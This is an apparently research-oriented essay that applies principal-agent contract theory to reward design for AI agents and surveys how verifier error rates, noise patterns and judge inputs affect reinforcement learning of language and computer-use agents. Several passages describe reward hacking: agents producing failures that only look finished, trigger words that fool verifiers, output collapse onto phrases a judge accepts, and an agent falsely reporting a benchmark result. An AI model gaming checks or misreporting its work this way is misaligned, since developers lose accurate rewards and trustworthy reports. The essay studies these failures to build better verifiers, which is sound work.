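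A signal can be valuable even if the agent can't influence it. Holmström's 1979 paper describes a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, though the machine can also fail because of a component outside his control. Knowing which component failed improves the contract, because it can then pay him more for the same running time when that outside component was the cause. Similarly, a web agent's reward would improve with a record of server outages, or with the scores of other attempts at the same task, which show how hard the task was.

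Under the principle, any informative signal has positive value, even a very noisy one, provided it is free to obtain and the contract can use it optimally. But the principle doesn't determine how large that value is, and Holmström warns that it can fail if the principal has already restricted the contract to a simple kind, such as one linear in the signals. His proof also requires only that the agent can't benefit from a small change in effort, instead of considering all the agent's possible choices. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the original result may not hold when this shortcut is invalid, though a signal that is informative in a stronger, global sense still has value in almost all cases.

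Applying the principle to reinforcement learning raises a more basic difficulty. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk-neutral, because the principal can let the agent keep the whole payoff in return for a fixed fee. The agent then has every reason to work well without being watched. A standard reinforcement learning agent is risk-neutral because it maximises expected return, and developers can subtract any fee they like from its reward. If they could also give it the true payoff, no extra observation would ever be worth using. But an evaluator that can't see the state doesn't know the true payoff, so the main use of an extra observation in training is to bring the reward closer to the true return. Information about the agent's actions is useful only as far as it helps with that.

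### When an exact measure rewards the wrong work

Rewarding a signal can produce poor work overall even if the signal is free of noise and reveals exactly what the agent did on one part of a job. Accountants call this problem a lack of congruity. Budde notes that it can't arise in models where the agent has a single action, and traces its study to Feltham and Xie in 1994. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion can be calculated in a simple case.

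Let the vector a list how much effort the agent puts into each task. The true value of the work is b·a, the sum of the efforts weighted by their importance. The evaluator sees only g·a, a measure with different weights, and rewards the agent with α times that measure. Effort reduces the agent's utility by |a|²/2, and there is no noise.

1. The agent maximises α g·a − |a|²/2, so it chooses a = αg.
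2. The surplus, meaning true value minus effort cost, is then α b·g − α²|g|²/2.
3. The best reward strength is α = b·g / |g|², which gives a surplus of (b·g)² / (2|g|²).
4. If the reward were the true value, the agent would choose a = b, for a surplus of |b|²/2.
5. Dividing the two surpluses gives (b·g)² / (|b|²|g|²) = cos²θ, where θ is the angle between b and g.

A more complex reward based on the same measure would do no better, because the agent would still reach any given score with the least effort, by working in proportion to g.

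| Value of the work | What the evaluator measures | Best reward | Agent's effort | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ + a₂ | a₁ | a₁ | (1, 0) | 1/2 |
| a₁ | a₁ + a₂ | ½(a₁ + a₂) | (½, ½) | 1/2 |
| a₁ | a₁ + a₂, and a₂ separately | (a₁ + a₂) − a₂ | (1, 0) | 1 |

With b = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), the evaluator knows exactly how much work the agent did on the first task, but the agent ignores the second, so half the surplus is lost. The middle row is an example from Holmström's lecture, where the second activity is worthless manipulation that raises the score. The strength of the reward matters a great deal here, because at α = 1 the agent puts full effort into both activities, and the effort wasted on manipulation cancels all the value of the real work.

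The last row adds a direct measure of the manipulation. This measure would be useless as a reward on its own, since the activity has no value, but subtracting it from the first measure recovers the whole surplus. A log entry showing whether the agent used a forbidden source works the same way. Developers should therefore judge a new observation by what it contributes when combined with the signals they already use. If it can't help them reward the missing part of b or cancel an unwanted part of g, its best weight is zero, however accurately it records what the agent did.

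*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* extends the index to more general effort costs and finds that the original version depends on context, so the angle is not a fixed property of the measure. In the first row of the table, suppose the second task costs the agent four times as much per unit of squared effort. A good agent would then do little of it, so ignoring it loses only 20% of the attainable surplus. If the second task costs a quarter as much, ignoring it loses 80%.

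### Effort moves to what is measured

In that model the unmeasured task goes undone. The damage can be worse when tasks compete for the agent's time, a case Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. The lecture gives the example of a salesperson whose sales are easy to count but whose effect on the firm's reputation is hard to measure. With a higher commission, the salesperson gives up more money for each hour spent on reputation, and so spends fewer hours on it. The principal should therefore pay less than the full value of a sale, even though sales are perfectly measurable. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, reputation is essential, and nothing measures it, the best commission is zero.

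Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this to reward design. They argue that designers will routinely leave out things that matter, because they can't think of every circumstance or don't know how to express some of their aims as a reward. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a group of targets without finishing the race. For self-driving cars, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers may need to weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that less reliable rewards for cooperative driving can have an effect. Their argument is from economics, and they don't test it.

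For example, suppose a coding agent has 100 steps to divide between writing a feature and checking that it broke nothing else, and the value of its work to the user is the square root of the writing steps plus the square root of the checking steps. Before training, it writes for 80 steps and checks for 20, for a value of about 13.4. The evaluator can see only the feature, so it rewards only the square root of the writing steps. After training, the agent writes for all 100 steps. The measured part rises from 8.9 to 10, but the true value falls from 13.4 to 10.

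Trained agents usually face such trade-offs because developers limit how many steps they may take or how much text they may produce. Leaving some work out of the reward does harm when that work competes with the rewarded work. But finding a bug and writing a test for it may help each other, in which case rewarding one also encourages the other.

### What changes in training

The economic results depend on assumptions that don't always hold in training. An employee dislikes effort and has to be paid, so halving the employee's bonus leads to less work, but halving every reward that a reinforcement learning agent receives leaves its best policy unchanged. In training, a reward's strength matters only relative to something else, such as a penalty for each step or the penalty for departing from the starting policy that developers often add when they train language models. With a departure penalty,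 the effort cost in the worked case can stand for the size of the departure. A weak reward then changes the model less, and zero reward, the counterpart of a fixed salary, leaves it unchanged.

Reward points, unlike an employer's payments, cost a developer nothing. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between adjusting the rewards of agents whose training one controls and paying agents that belong to someone else. Contract theory carries over more directly to the second case, since the payments are real. For a developer's own agent, an observation that only reduces the reward needed for the same behaviour has no value.

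A risk-averse worker demands extra pay for a noisy bonus. A reinforcement learning agent needs no such compensation, but it does need more attempts to find out which behaviour earns more, roughly in proportion to the variance of the reward. Suppose the current reward has a noise variance of 1, and a second score estimates the same quantity with independent noise of variance 9. An average that gives the second score a weight of 10% has a variance of 0.9, which saves about a tenth of the attempts. A plain average has a variance of 2.5 and needs two and a half times as many attempts as the current reward alone. Holmström's conclusion that a noisy but informative signal is worth having still holds, but only if the developer gives the signal a suitable weight. More attempts don't correct errors that consistently favour one policy, as when a checker always passes a hidden failure.

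In Holmström's model, an employer can deter shirking with very rare random inspections, provided they are precise and the penalty is large, because the worker knows the rule and reasons about it in advance. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives may go through thousands of attempts without being penalised, while training strengthens the behaviour the penalty was meant to deter.

The largest gap is probably that the economic models assume the principal knows what the agent could do and how likely each result would be. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, explain that the best payment for an outcome depends on what the outcome reveals about the agent's action, and is highly sensitive to the exact probabilities. They prove that a principal who can only sample the results of each action cannot in general find a nearly optimal contract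 without strong assumptions, such as that no possible outcome is extremely rare. A rare outcome can be strong evidence about the agent's action but be missing from the sample. More encouragingly, Demougin and Fluet (1998) show that when the parties are risk-neutral and a convexity condition holds, a two-valued summary can carry all the relevant information. This lends some support to pass/fail rewards, but a designer still needs the probabilities to decide which observations should count as a pass.

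Developers who train agents have even less information, because training can produce actions that no one had listed, such as circling the targets in the boat race. A signal that was uninformative for the old policies may be the only one that reveals a new exploit.

### Observing progress before the end

The extra observations discussed so far describe the attempt as a whole, but an evaluator may also see the agent's progress partway through. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) works out when this benefits a principal. In its model, the agent takes an action, reaches an intermediate state, then takes a second action that leads to the outcome. The principal sees the intermediate state and the outcome but neither action. The paper compares an ordinary contract, which pays only for outcomes, with two alternatives. One also pays for reaching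 certain intermediate states, and the other stops the work if the agent reaches a bad state.

In one example, a teacher values a working program at 5. A student who makes an initial effort, at a cost of 1.8, has a 90% chance of passing a mid-term presentation, and a student who makes none always fails it. Passing guarantees a working program, while a student who fails and makes no further effort still has a 10% chance of producing one. If the teacher pays only for the finished program, some of the payment rewards lucky students who did no work, and the best such contract leaves the teacher with about 2.53 on average. Paying 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for the program leaves 2.659. Under the paper's rule that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, paying 2 for the presentation and nothing for the program would leave 2.75.

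The presentation is useful because it shows whether the student made the initial effort. Zhang and Fang prove that rewarding intermediate states has no benefit if there is only one possible first action, because the state reached then depends only on luck, even if it predicts the outcome well. There is also no benefit if each outcome can come from only one intermediate state, since the outcome already reveals which state the agent passed through. Both results agree with the informativeness principle. If each first action leads to its own intermediate state, the benefit can be large, and in one constructed case it grows in proportion to the number of first actions times the number of second actions.

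Stopping early can help whether the intermediate state reflects the agent's choice or only luck. In a second example, an employer values a finished job at 10, and doing it properly costs the worker 8 at the start. Under the best ordinary contract, which pays 8 for success, the worker skips the initial effort and tries to rescue the job later, and the employer earns 1.2. If the employer pays 8.2 for success but ends the job when an interim review goes badly, the worker makes the initial effort and the employer earns about 1.8. Neither type of contract is always better, because stopping early also ends some jobs that the worker could still have rescued.

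These results are about wages, and much of the gain comes from paying less for the same work, which doesn't help a developer whose reward points are free. Two other benefits do carry over to training. An intermediate observation can distinguish an agent that succeeded through good early choices from one that was lucky, so training reinforces the right behaviour after fewer attempts, and stopping hopeless attempts saves computing time. But Zhang and Fang's principal always sees the final outcome. An evaluator that can't see it might also use an intermediate state as evidence of whether the task succeeded, so a state that predicts the outcome could be worth observing even if it provides no information about the agent's first action.

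## How is the quality of a signal measured?

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked, so developers usually compare evaluators by counting each one's mistakes on attempts with known outcomes. Several scores summarise those counts, and they can rank the same evaluators differently.

### Error rates and the scores built on them

Suppose an evaluator either accepts or rejects each attempt. Its true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of successful attempts that it accepts. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Neither is informative alone, because an evaluator that accepts everything has a perfect TPR and one that rejects everything has a perfect FPR. Let q be the share of attempts that succeed. The common summary scores are then

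- accuracy = q × TPR + (1 − q) × (1 − FPR), the share of all verdicts that are right
- precision = q × TPR / (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR), the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded
- balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures
- Cohen's kappa = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c is the accuracy that an evaluator would reach by accepting the same share of attempts at random

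The table applies them to two real judges and to one that rejects everything. The first judge has a TPR of 75.0% and an FPR of 27.9%, and the second has 71.3% and 13.9%. Sun and colleagues measured both pairs of rates on desktop tasks, and the precision they reported implies that about 44% of the attempts succeeded. The lower half of the table shows how the same judges would perform on harder tasks, where only 10% of attempts succeed.

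| Attempts that succeed | Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | First | 73% | 68% | 74% | 0.47 |
| 44% | Second | 80% | 80% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 44% | Rejects everything | 56% | none | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | First | 72% | 23% | 74% | 0.24 |
| 10% | Second | 85% | 36% | 79% | 0.40 |
| 10% | Rejects everything | 90% | none | 50% | 0 |

On the harder tasks, a useless judge that rejects every attempt has the highest accuracy, because 900 of every 1,000 attempts fail. Precision, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes, falls steeply for the other two judges, although neither has become worse at telling a success from a failure. The first accepts 75 of the 100 successes and 251 of the 900 failures, so about 23% of the attempts it rewards are real successes. The second accepts 71 successes and 125 failures, for a precision of about 36%.

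Precision matters most to a developer who keeps the accepted attempts and trains the agent to imitate them. With the first judge, more than three quarters of these examples would show failures, though the share was even higher in the original mix. Precision does not measure how many successes the judge rejects, so a judge that accepts one successful attempt and rejects everything else has a precision of 100%.

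Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the success rate q, which makes it better for comparing judges across sets of tasks, but it doesn't measure how many of the accepted attempts actually succeeded. It also weights the two kinds of error equally. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still depends on q, because its numerator equals 2q(1 − q)(TPR − FPR), which shrinks as success becomes rare. A judge with a kappa of 0.4 on hard tasks can therefore be better than one with a kappa of 0.45 on easier tasks.

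Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compares automated judges of web tasks with human labels. On one set of 140 runs, two judges had kappas of 0.43 and 0.44, but the first accepted 10% of failures and rejected 44% of successes, while the second accepted 22% and rejected 33%. On a second set, of 106 runs, replacing the language model inside one judge with a newer one raised kappa from 0.26 to 0.31 and accuracy from 64% to 74%, but the difference between TPR and FPR fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.45. The new version was better at rejecting failures, which made up most of that set, and worse at accepting successes. The best judge on that set had an FPR of only 8%, but its precision, calculated from the published rates, was about 62%, because only around 16% of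 the runs had succeeded.

### The reward gap

Reinforcement learning doesn't just keep the accepted attempts. It compares attempts and strengthens whatever earned more than the alternatives, so an evaluator can be useful even if most of what it accepts is wrong. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a successful attempt earns TPR on average and a failed one earns FPR. The average reward gap between success and failure is therefore

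Δ = TPR − FPR

which statisticians call Youden's index. An agent that succeeds in a share q of its attempts earns FPR + Δ × q on average. The first term is the same for every agent, so if the error rates are fixed and Δ is positive, a more successful agent always earns more. For the two judges in the table, Δ is 0.47 and 0.57. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a different scale, since it equals (1 + Δ) / 2.

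*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for learning from this. The paper studies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. The subtraction removes the constant FPR term. In the simplest version of the analysis, training changes the probability of a failure, p, as follows.

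1. After the subtraction and division, a success scores higher than a failure by Δ/σ on average.
2. A training step with learning rate η lowers the log-odds of failure by η × p(1 − p) × Δ/σ.
3. Converting log-odds back to a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p), so p changes at the rate −η × (Δ/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor apart from Δ is positive, so the agent improves if Δ > 0, drifts if Δ = 0, and gets worse if Δ < 0. A smaller positive Δ slows learning but leads to the same end point. Training with Δ = 0.5 is estimated to take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. With a penalty for departing from the starting policy, however, a smaller Δ also leaves the agent closer to that policy, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as learning speed.

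Rad and colleagues tested the condition by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts of the problems' tests. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Reward gap | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
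| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim that noise affects only speed is less certain, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

Two verifiers with the same gap of 0.3 also gave different results. The strict one, which had only false negatives, did better than the lenient one, which had none. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress with the lenient one. The division by σ is probably a better explanation. Early in training, when 87% of attempts fail, the strict verifier gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. By the paper's formula, Δ/σ is then about 1.55 for the strict verifier and 0.68 for the lenient one. The strict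 verifier still has an advantage with the groups of eight attempts used in the experiment, but a much smaller one, since most of its groups contain no reward.

### How much random error is tolerable?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But another model of about the same size collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted, although Δ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. The condition that Δ must be positive comes from an idealised model, and real training runs can fail while Δ is still well above zero.

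How the errors are grouped also affects training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems under several patterns of random error, all with false positive and false negative rates of 10%. With correct rewards, the model's best validation score was 0.900. Inverting the rewards of a whole group of attempts lowered this to 0.891, inverting those of single attempts to 0.864, and inverting single test results to 0.854.

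Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses that group's update but preserves the comparison between its attempts. If this happens to one group in ten, the average update is 80% of the correct one and points the same way. Inverting the rewards of single attempts scrambles the comparisons within a group, and dividing by σ distorts them further. Some of these patterns had only two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. In the paper's main result, average scores were within one percentage point of the correct-reward baseline for whole-group error rates up to 20%, but at 20% the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

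In all these experiments the errors are random, so the agent can't learn to cause them. But if a checker fails whenever a window is too narrow to show the "unsaved changes" mark, the agent could learn to narrow the window.

### When the average misleads

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of successes, 5% of ordinary failures, and 95% of failures that look finished, such as an edited file that was never saved. Before training, finished-looking failures make up 2% of all failures. The measured false positive rate is

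0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.8%

and the reward gap is about 0.83, far better than either judge in the first table. An honest attempt that succeeds 60% of the time, and otherwise fails in the ordinary way, earns 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56 on average. A finished-looking failure earns 0.95. Training therefore favours the finished-looking failure, and better work can't reverse this, since even an agent that always succeeded would earn only 0.90. Once nearly all failures are of this kind, the false positive rate is close to 95% and the gap has fallen to about −0.05.

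The condition Δ > 0 held at the start and would have correctly predicted the direction of learning if the mix of failures had stayed the same. In the longer run, the important quantity is the highest acceptance rate among the kinds of failure the agent can learn to produce, which is much harder to measure. In a test set of 500 attempts with a 60% success rate, only about four would be finished-looking failures, and a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss them.

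The same example shows why two repairs of equal size can have very different effects. Out of every 1,000 failures, the verifier wrongly accepts 49 ordinary ones and 19 finished-looking ones. Correcting 19 of either kind lowers the false positive rate to 4.9%, but only correcting the finished-looking ones removes the incentive. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that, in real training, two verifier patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

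In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested which verifier errors do harm. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that was exact apart from one deliberate flaw. In one condition it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the models got 85.6% of answers correct without the flaw, 64.3% with "Certainly", and 0.6% with "python".

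Both words earned full reward but led to different behaviour. A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic as before, but its accuracy stopped rising because nearly every answer now earned the reward, which left nothing to learn from. A model that wrote "python" produced code followed by an invented output, so training reinforced a method that was usually wrong. To predict such differences, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how far above or below average the exact verifier scores answers containing it. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out because correct answers earned the reward without them.

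Another of their tests showed that a verifier with a lower error rate can be less safe to train with. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. A second accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer errors before training, yet training with it gave worse results. The one-sided error seems to have pushed the models steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

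The average can also make a signal look worse than it is. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, its false negative rate began close to 100%, which put the reward gap near zero. Both models still learned, one by switching to Chinese and the other by repeating certain English words that confused the language detector. An agent can learn to avoid false negatives just as it can learn to trigger false positives, and avoiding false negatives usually does less damage to the work.

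These flaws were artificial, and each verifier had only one. With real verifiers, the harm varies. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, more than 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judging model tended to accept as an answer. In another, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems barely changed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) suggests looking for such differences before training by measuring a test suite's false positives for each task, instead of reporting a single rate.

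### Measuring errors during training

Developers can't, in general, detect the problem from the training record, for example by looking for a sudden rise in reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The share of all answers that are correct is then the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct, but the reward curve shows only the acceptance rate. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers grows from 10% to 30%, reward goes up even though the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 42%.

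The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier and agent. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, which are identical in both worlds, so the answers, rewards and updates follow the same distribution. Any alarm based on that record would go off equally often in both. The result assumes that nothing else in the record gives information about correctness. It doesn't apply to a person who reads the answers and knows something about the task, because that person brings in outside information.

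Estimating a false positive rate requires an independent check of accepted attempts, repeated as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Its false negatives were concentrated on the hardest problems, where it rejected 49% of correct answers, compared with 0.6% on the easiest.

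Repeated measurements can still be hard to interpret. Plesner and colleagues trained one agent against a judge with 4 billion parameters and another against a judge with 30 billion. The agent trained against the smaller judge peaked at 0.70 on the real tests, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. The other agent reached 0.87. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, but the smaller one had lower precision. However, the judges were scoring different agents by then, and precision falls whenever the agent gets worse, so the smaller judge's lower precision may have partly resulted from the bad training. To compare the judges, a developer would have to run both on the same attempts.

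### Error and regret

Regret is the true return that a developer loses by training on a signal. It equals the best attainable true return minus the true return of the policy that earns the most reward from the signal. A signal's average error on test data guarantees a small regret only when that error is extremely small.

1. Suppose that for every kind of attempt the agent could learn to make, the signal's average reward is within δ of the true value.
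2. The best policy then earns at least its true value minus δ, and the policy that training selects earns at least as much as that.
3. The selected policy's true value is at least what it earns minus δ, so the regret is at most 2δ.
4. If the rarest kind of attempt makes up a share ε of the test data, and the average error there is D, the error on any one kind is at most D/ε. The regret is therefore at most 2D/ε.

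In the example with finished-looking failures, the average error is about 0.087. Finished-looking failures are 0.8% of all attempts, so the bound on regret is 2 × 0.087 / 0.008, or about 22. True values lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed 1 and a bound of 22 guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be about 0.0004, roughly 200 times lower. If the agent could learn a behaviour that never appeared in the test data, no average error above zero would be low enough.

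Correlation has the same weakness. Before training, the example verifier's verdicts correlate at 0.82 with true success, which most developers would consider very good. Suppose training then changes the agent until 90% of its attempts are failures that look finished and the rest are honest attempts. The correlation over the new attempts is about −0.01, even though the verifier hasn't changed, because nearly all of the attempts that made its verdicts informative are gone.

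Limiting how far training moves the policy limits the damage. If no kind of attempt may become more than ten times as common as before, failures that look finished can't exceed 8% of attempts. But the limit also holds back rare good behaviour, and Moya and colleagues show that a restriction based only on the policy and the verifier can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing some correct answers.

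### Comparing scores and step-by-step rewards

Error rates suit pass/fail verdicts, but an evaluator may instead give a score, or a reward at every step. Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how much they differ, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping is another harmless change to the reward. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. When these terms are summed into the discounted return, all values of Φ cancel except the first and last. If every attempt starts from the same state and Φ is zero at the end, each return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies is unaffected.

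In the file-editing task, with no discounting, let Φ be 0.5 while "Thursday" is in the editor and zero at the start and the end. The agent gains 0.5 when it types the word and loses 0.5 when the attempt finishes, whether or not it saved the file. An ordinary progress bonus differs only at the last step, where the agent keeps the 0.5, so an agent that types the word and stops still earns something. Unlike the reward based on Φ, this bonus does not preserve the ranking of policies.

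A useful distance between reward functions should therefore ignore scale, constants and shaping. One way to build such a distance is to compare the returns of whole attempts that begin in the same state. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of returns,

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

is 0 when the signals agree up to scale and a constant, and 1 when they are exact opposites. But it still depends on which attempts the developer includes. For the example verifier it is 0.30 on the attempts made before training and 0.71 on those made after. A distance that limits regret has to cover all the policies the agent might learn, which requires knowing a good deal about both the environment and the true reward.

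### Signals that are accurate but teach little

Training on an accurate signal can still be slow if the signal rarely distinguishes between the attempts being compared. With GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a task and makes eight attempts in each group. All eight fail in 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of groups, and even a perfect verifier then gives them all the same reward. At a success rate of 50%, all eight get the same reward in fewer than 1% of groups. Rad and colleagues likewise find that training without noise is fastest when about half of the attempts succeed.

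The value of a signal depends partly on the agent. On very hard tasks, an agent may learn more from a rough score for partial progress than from a perfect verdict on the outcome, because the score separates attempts that have the same outcome. For training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, the size of the differences between scores also matters. A signal that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50 ranks all attempts correctly, but the gap of 0.01 makes learning very slow unless the developer rescales it.

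### Whose verdict counts as correct?

All these measures need reference labels, and the people who supply them often disagree. In Rosset and colleagues' study, the kappa between human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 on whether a web task had succeeded, and 0.36 to 0.45 on whether the agent had carried it out well. Their verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.58 on the first question and 0.43 on the second. If a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, the same labels can't show that it is much better, even if it is.

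The annotators first judged the runs alone and then again after seeing the verifier's reasoning. They changed about 17% of their verdicts on success, nearly always from success to failure, and their agreement with the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had missed, which is plausible for long runs with many screenshots. But some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and agreement would rise in either case.

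The definition of success can matter as much as the care taken in applying it. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a true positive if only the answer counts, and a false positive if the reasoning counts too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that another team's annotators had labelled successful and, under their own guidelines, considered 8 of them failures.

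Such choices can considerably change how capable an agent appears. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, the benchmark's own judge passed 90.6% of runs by an agent built on GPT-5. Rosset and colleagues' verifier gave the same agent a success rate of 79.4% when it scored how well the agent had carried out the steps, and 71.0% when it scored whether the user's goal had been met.

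## Which records of a computer task best show whether it was done?

A judge's error rate depends partly on the records it receives. An evaluator of a computer-using agent might see the last few screenshots, every screenshot, a text outline of the page, a log of the agent's actions, the agent's reasoning and closing message, or an application's stored data. When the goal is a fact that the application stores, a program that reads the stored data has matched human verdicts better than a model judge. Many tasks have no such program, so developers use a model judge and must choose which records to give it.

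### What each record leaves out

The last few screenshots of a run may show the wrong window. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several desktop programs, compares a model judge with two human annotators on 518 intermediate checkpoints. The judge agreed closely with the annotators (kappa 0.87), and most of its errors came from visual ambiguity. It accepted some failed checkpoints because the action looked successful in the history while another window covered the result. It also rejected some completed checkpoints because the agent had minimised or switched the window after reaching the right state.

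A complete set of screenshots avoids the second error and can also expose false claims. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but an abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%. Even a complete set can't show what never appeared on the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a field in a collapsed panel and terminal output that has scrolled out of view. The evaluator also has to find the one screenshot that matters among dozens.

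An accessibility tree is a text outline of a page, listing its buttons, fields and labels. It preserves wording that may be too small to read in a screenshot, and a judge that can't process images can still read it. But it does not show what a picture looks like. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges for web agents, includes tasks that depend on appearance, such as buying the television with the widest bezel.

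As in the file-editing example, an action log can't confirm that the actions worked, and the agent's reasoning and closing message are only claims. But when the user asks a question, the closing message is the result they wanted. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators first gave too much credit to an agent that found a list of neighbourhood maps on a transit website but never gave it to the user. A judge that reads every screenshot but not the closing message could make the same mistake.

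An application's stored state can show exactly which value is in each spreadsheet cell. It is much less useful for judging how a document looks, and a program that reads it checks only what the programmer thought to include.

### Judging from the last five screenshots

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 27 vision-language models judge computer tasks. The team built web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows environments, wrote and screened about 800 instructions, and ran agents from four model families on them. Three annotators independently judged each run after reading every screenshot, thought and action. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers decided the rest. The team discarded about a tenth of the runs for quality problems. Of the remaining 1,019, 43% were successes.

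Each judge received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of the runs, and the weakest on 69.4%. The judges were models released by about May 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Scores were much lower on a hard subset of 284 runs. Annotators had disagreed on most of these, and the team chose them so that about 70% were failures. The best judge scored 69.7% and the average judge 52%. Rejecting every run would also score about 70%, but the best judge was still informative because it accepted 70% of the successes and 30% of the failures, a reward gap of about 0.40. The weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted nearly 99% of both, so its reward gap was about zero.

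The team chose these runs for their difficulty, so 52% is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. It may be a better guide to accuracy during training, because training can make failed tasks that look finished more common.

Across all the judges, about three failures were wrongly accepted for every success wrongly rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. In one example, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data were visibly nonzero. In another, the task required running "git status", but the command never appeared in the terminal, and the agent's own account of its work obscured the omission.

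OSReward shows how well a model reads the record, but not how much the record leaves out. The annotators also worked from screenshots and text, so they could have labelled a failed run a success if the failure didn't show in either.

Judges may also miss evidence that is in the record. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, on nearly 100,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed, then gave it the same records as the other judges. On the hard subset, training raised the share of failures it caught from 14.1% to 57.6%, but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 97.7% to 66.3%. Its reward gap, the difference between the shares of successes and failures it accepted, rose from about 0.12 to 0.24. Much of the change therefore came from a stricter threshold, but the judge also got better at telling successes from failures.

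### The agent's text and the final page

The OSReward team then changed one part of the input at a time.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and the last two | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Change nothing, but sample the verdict again at random | Almost none | 6–9% |

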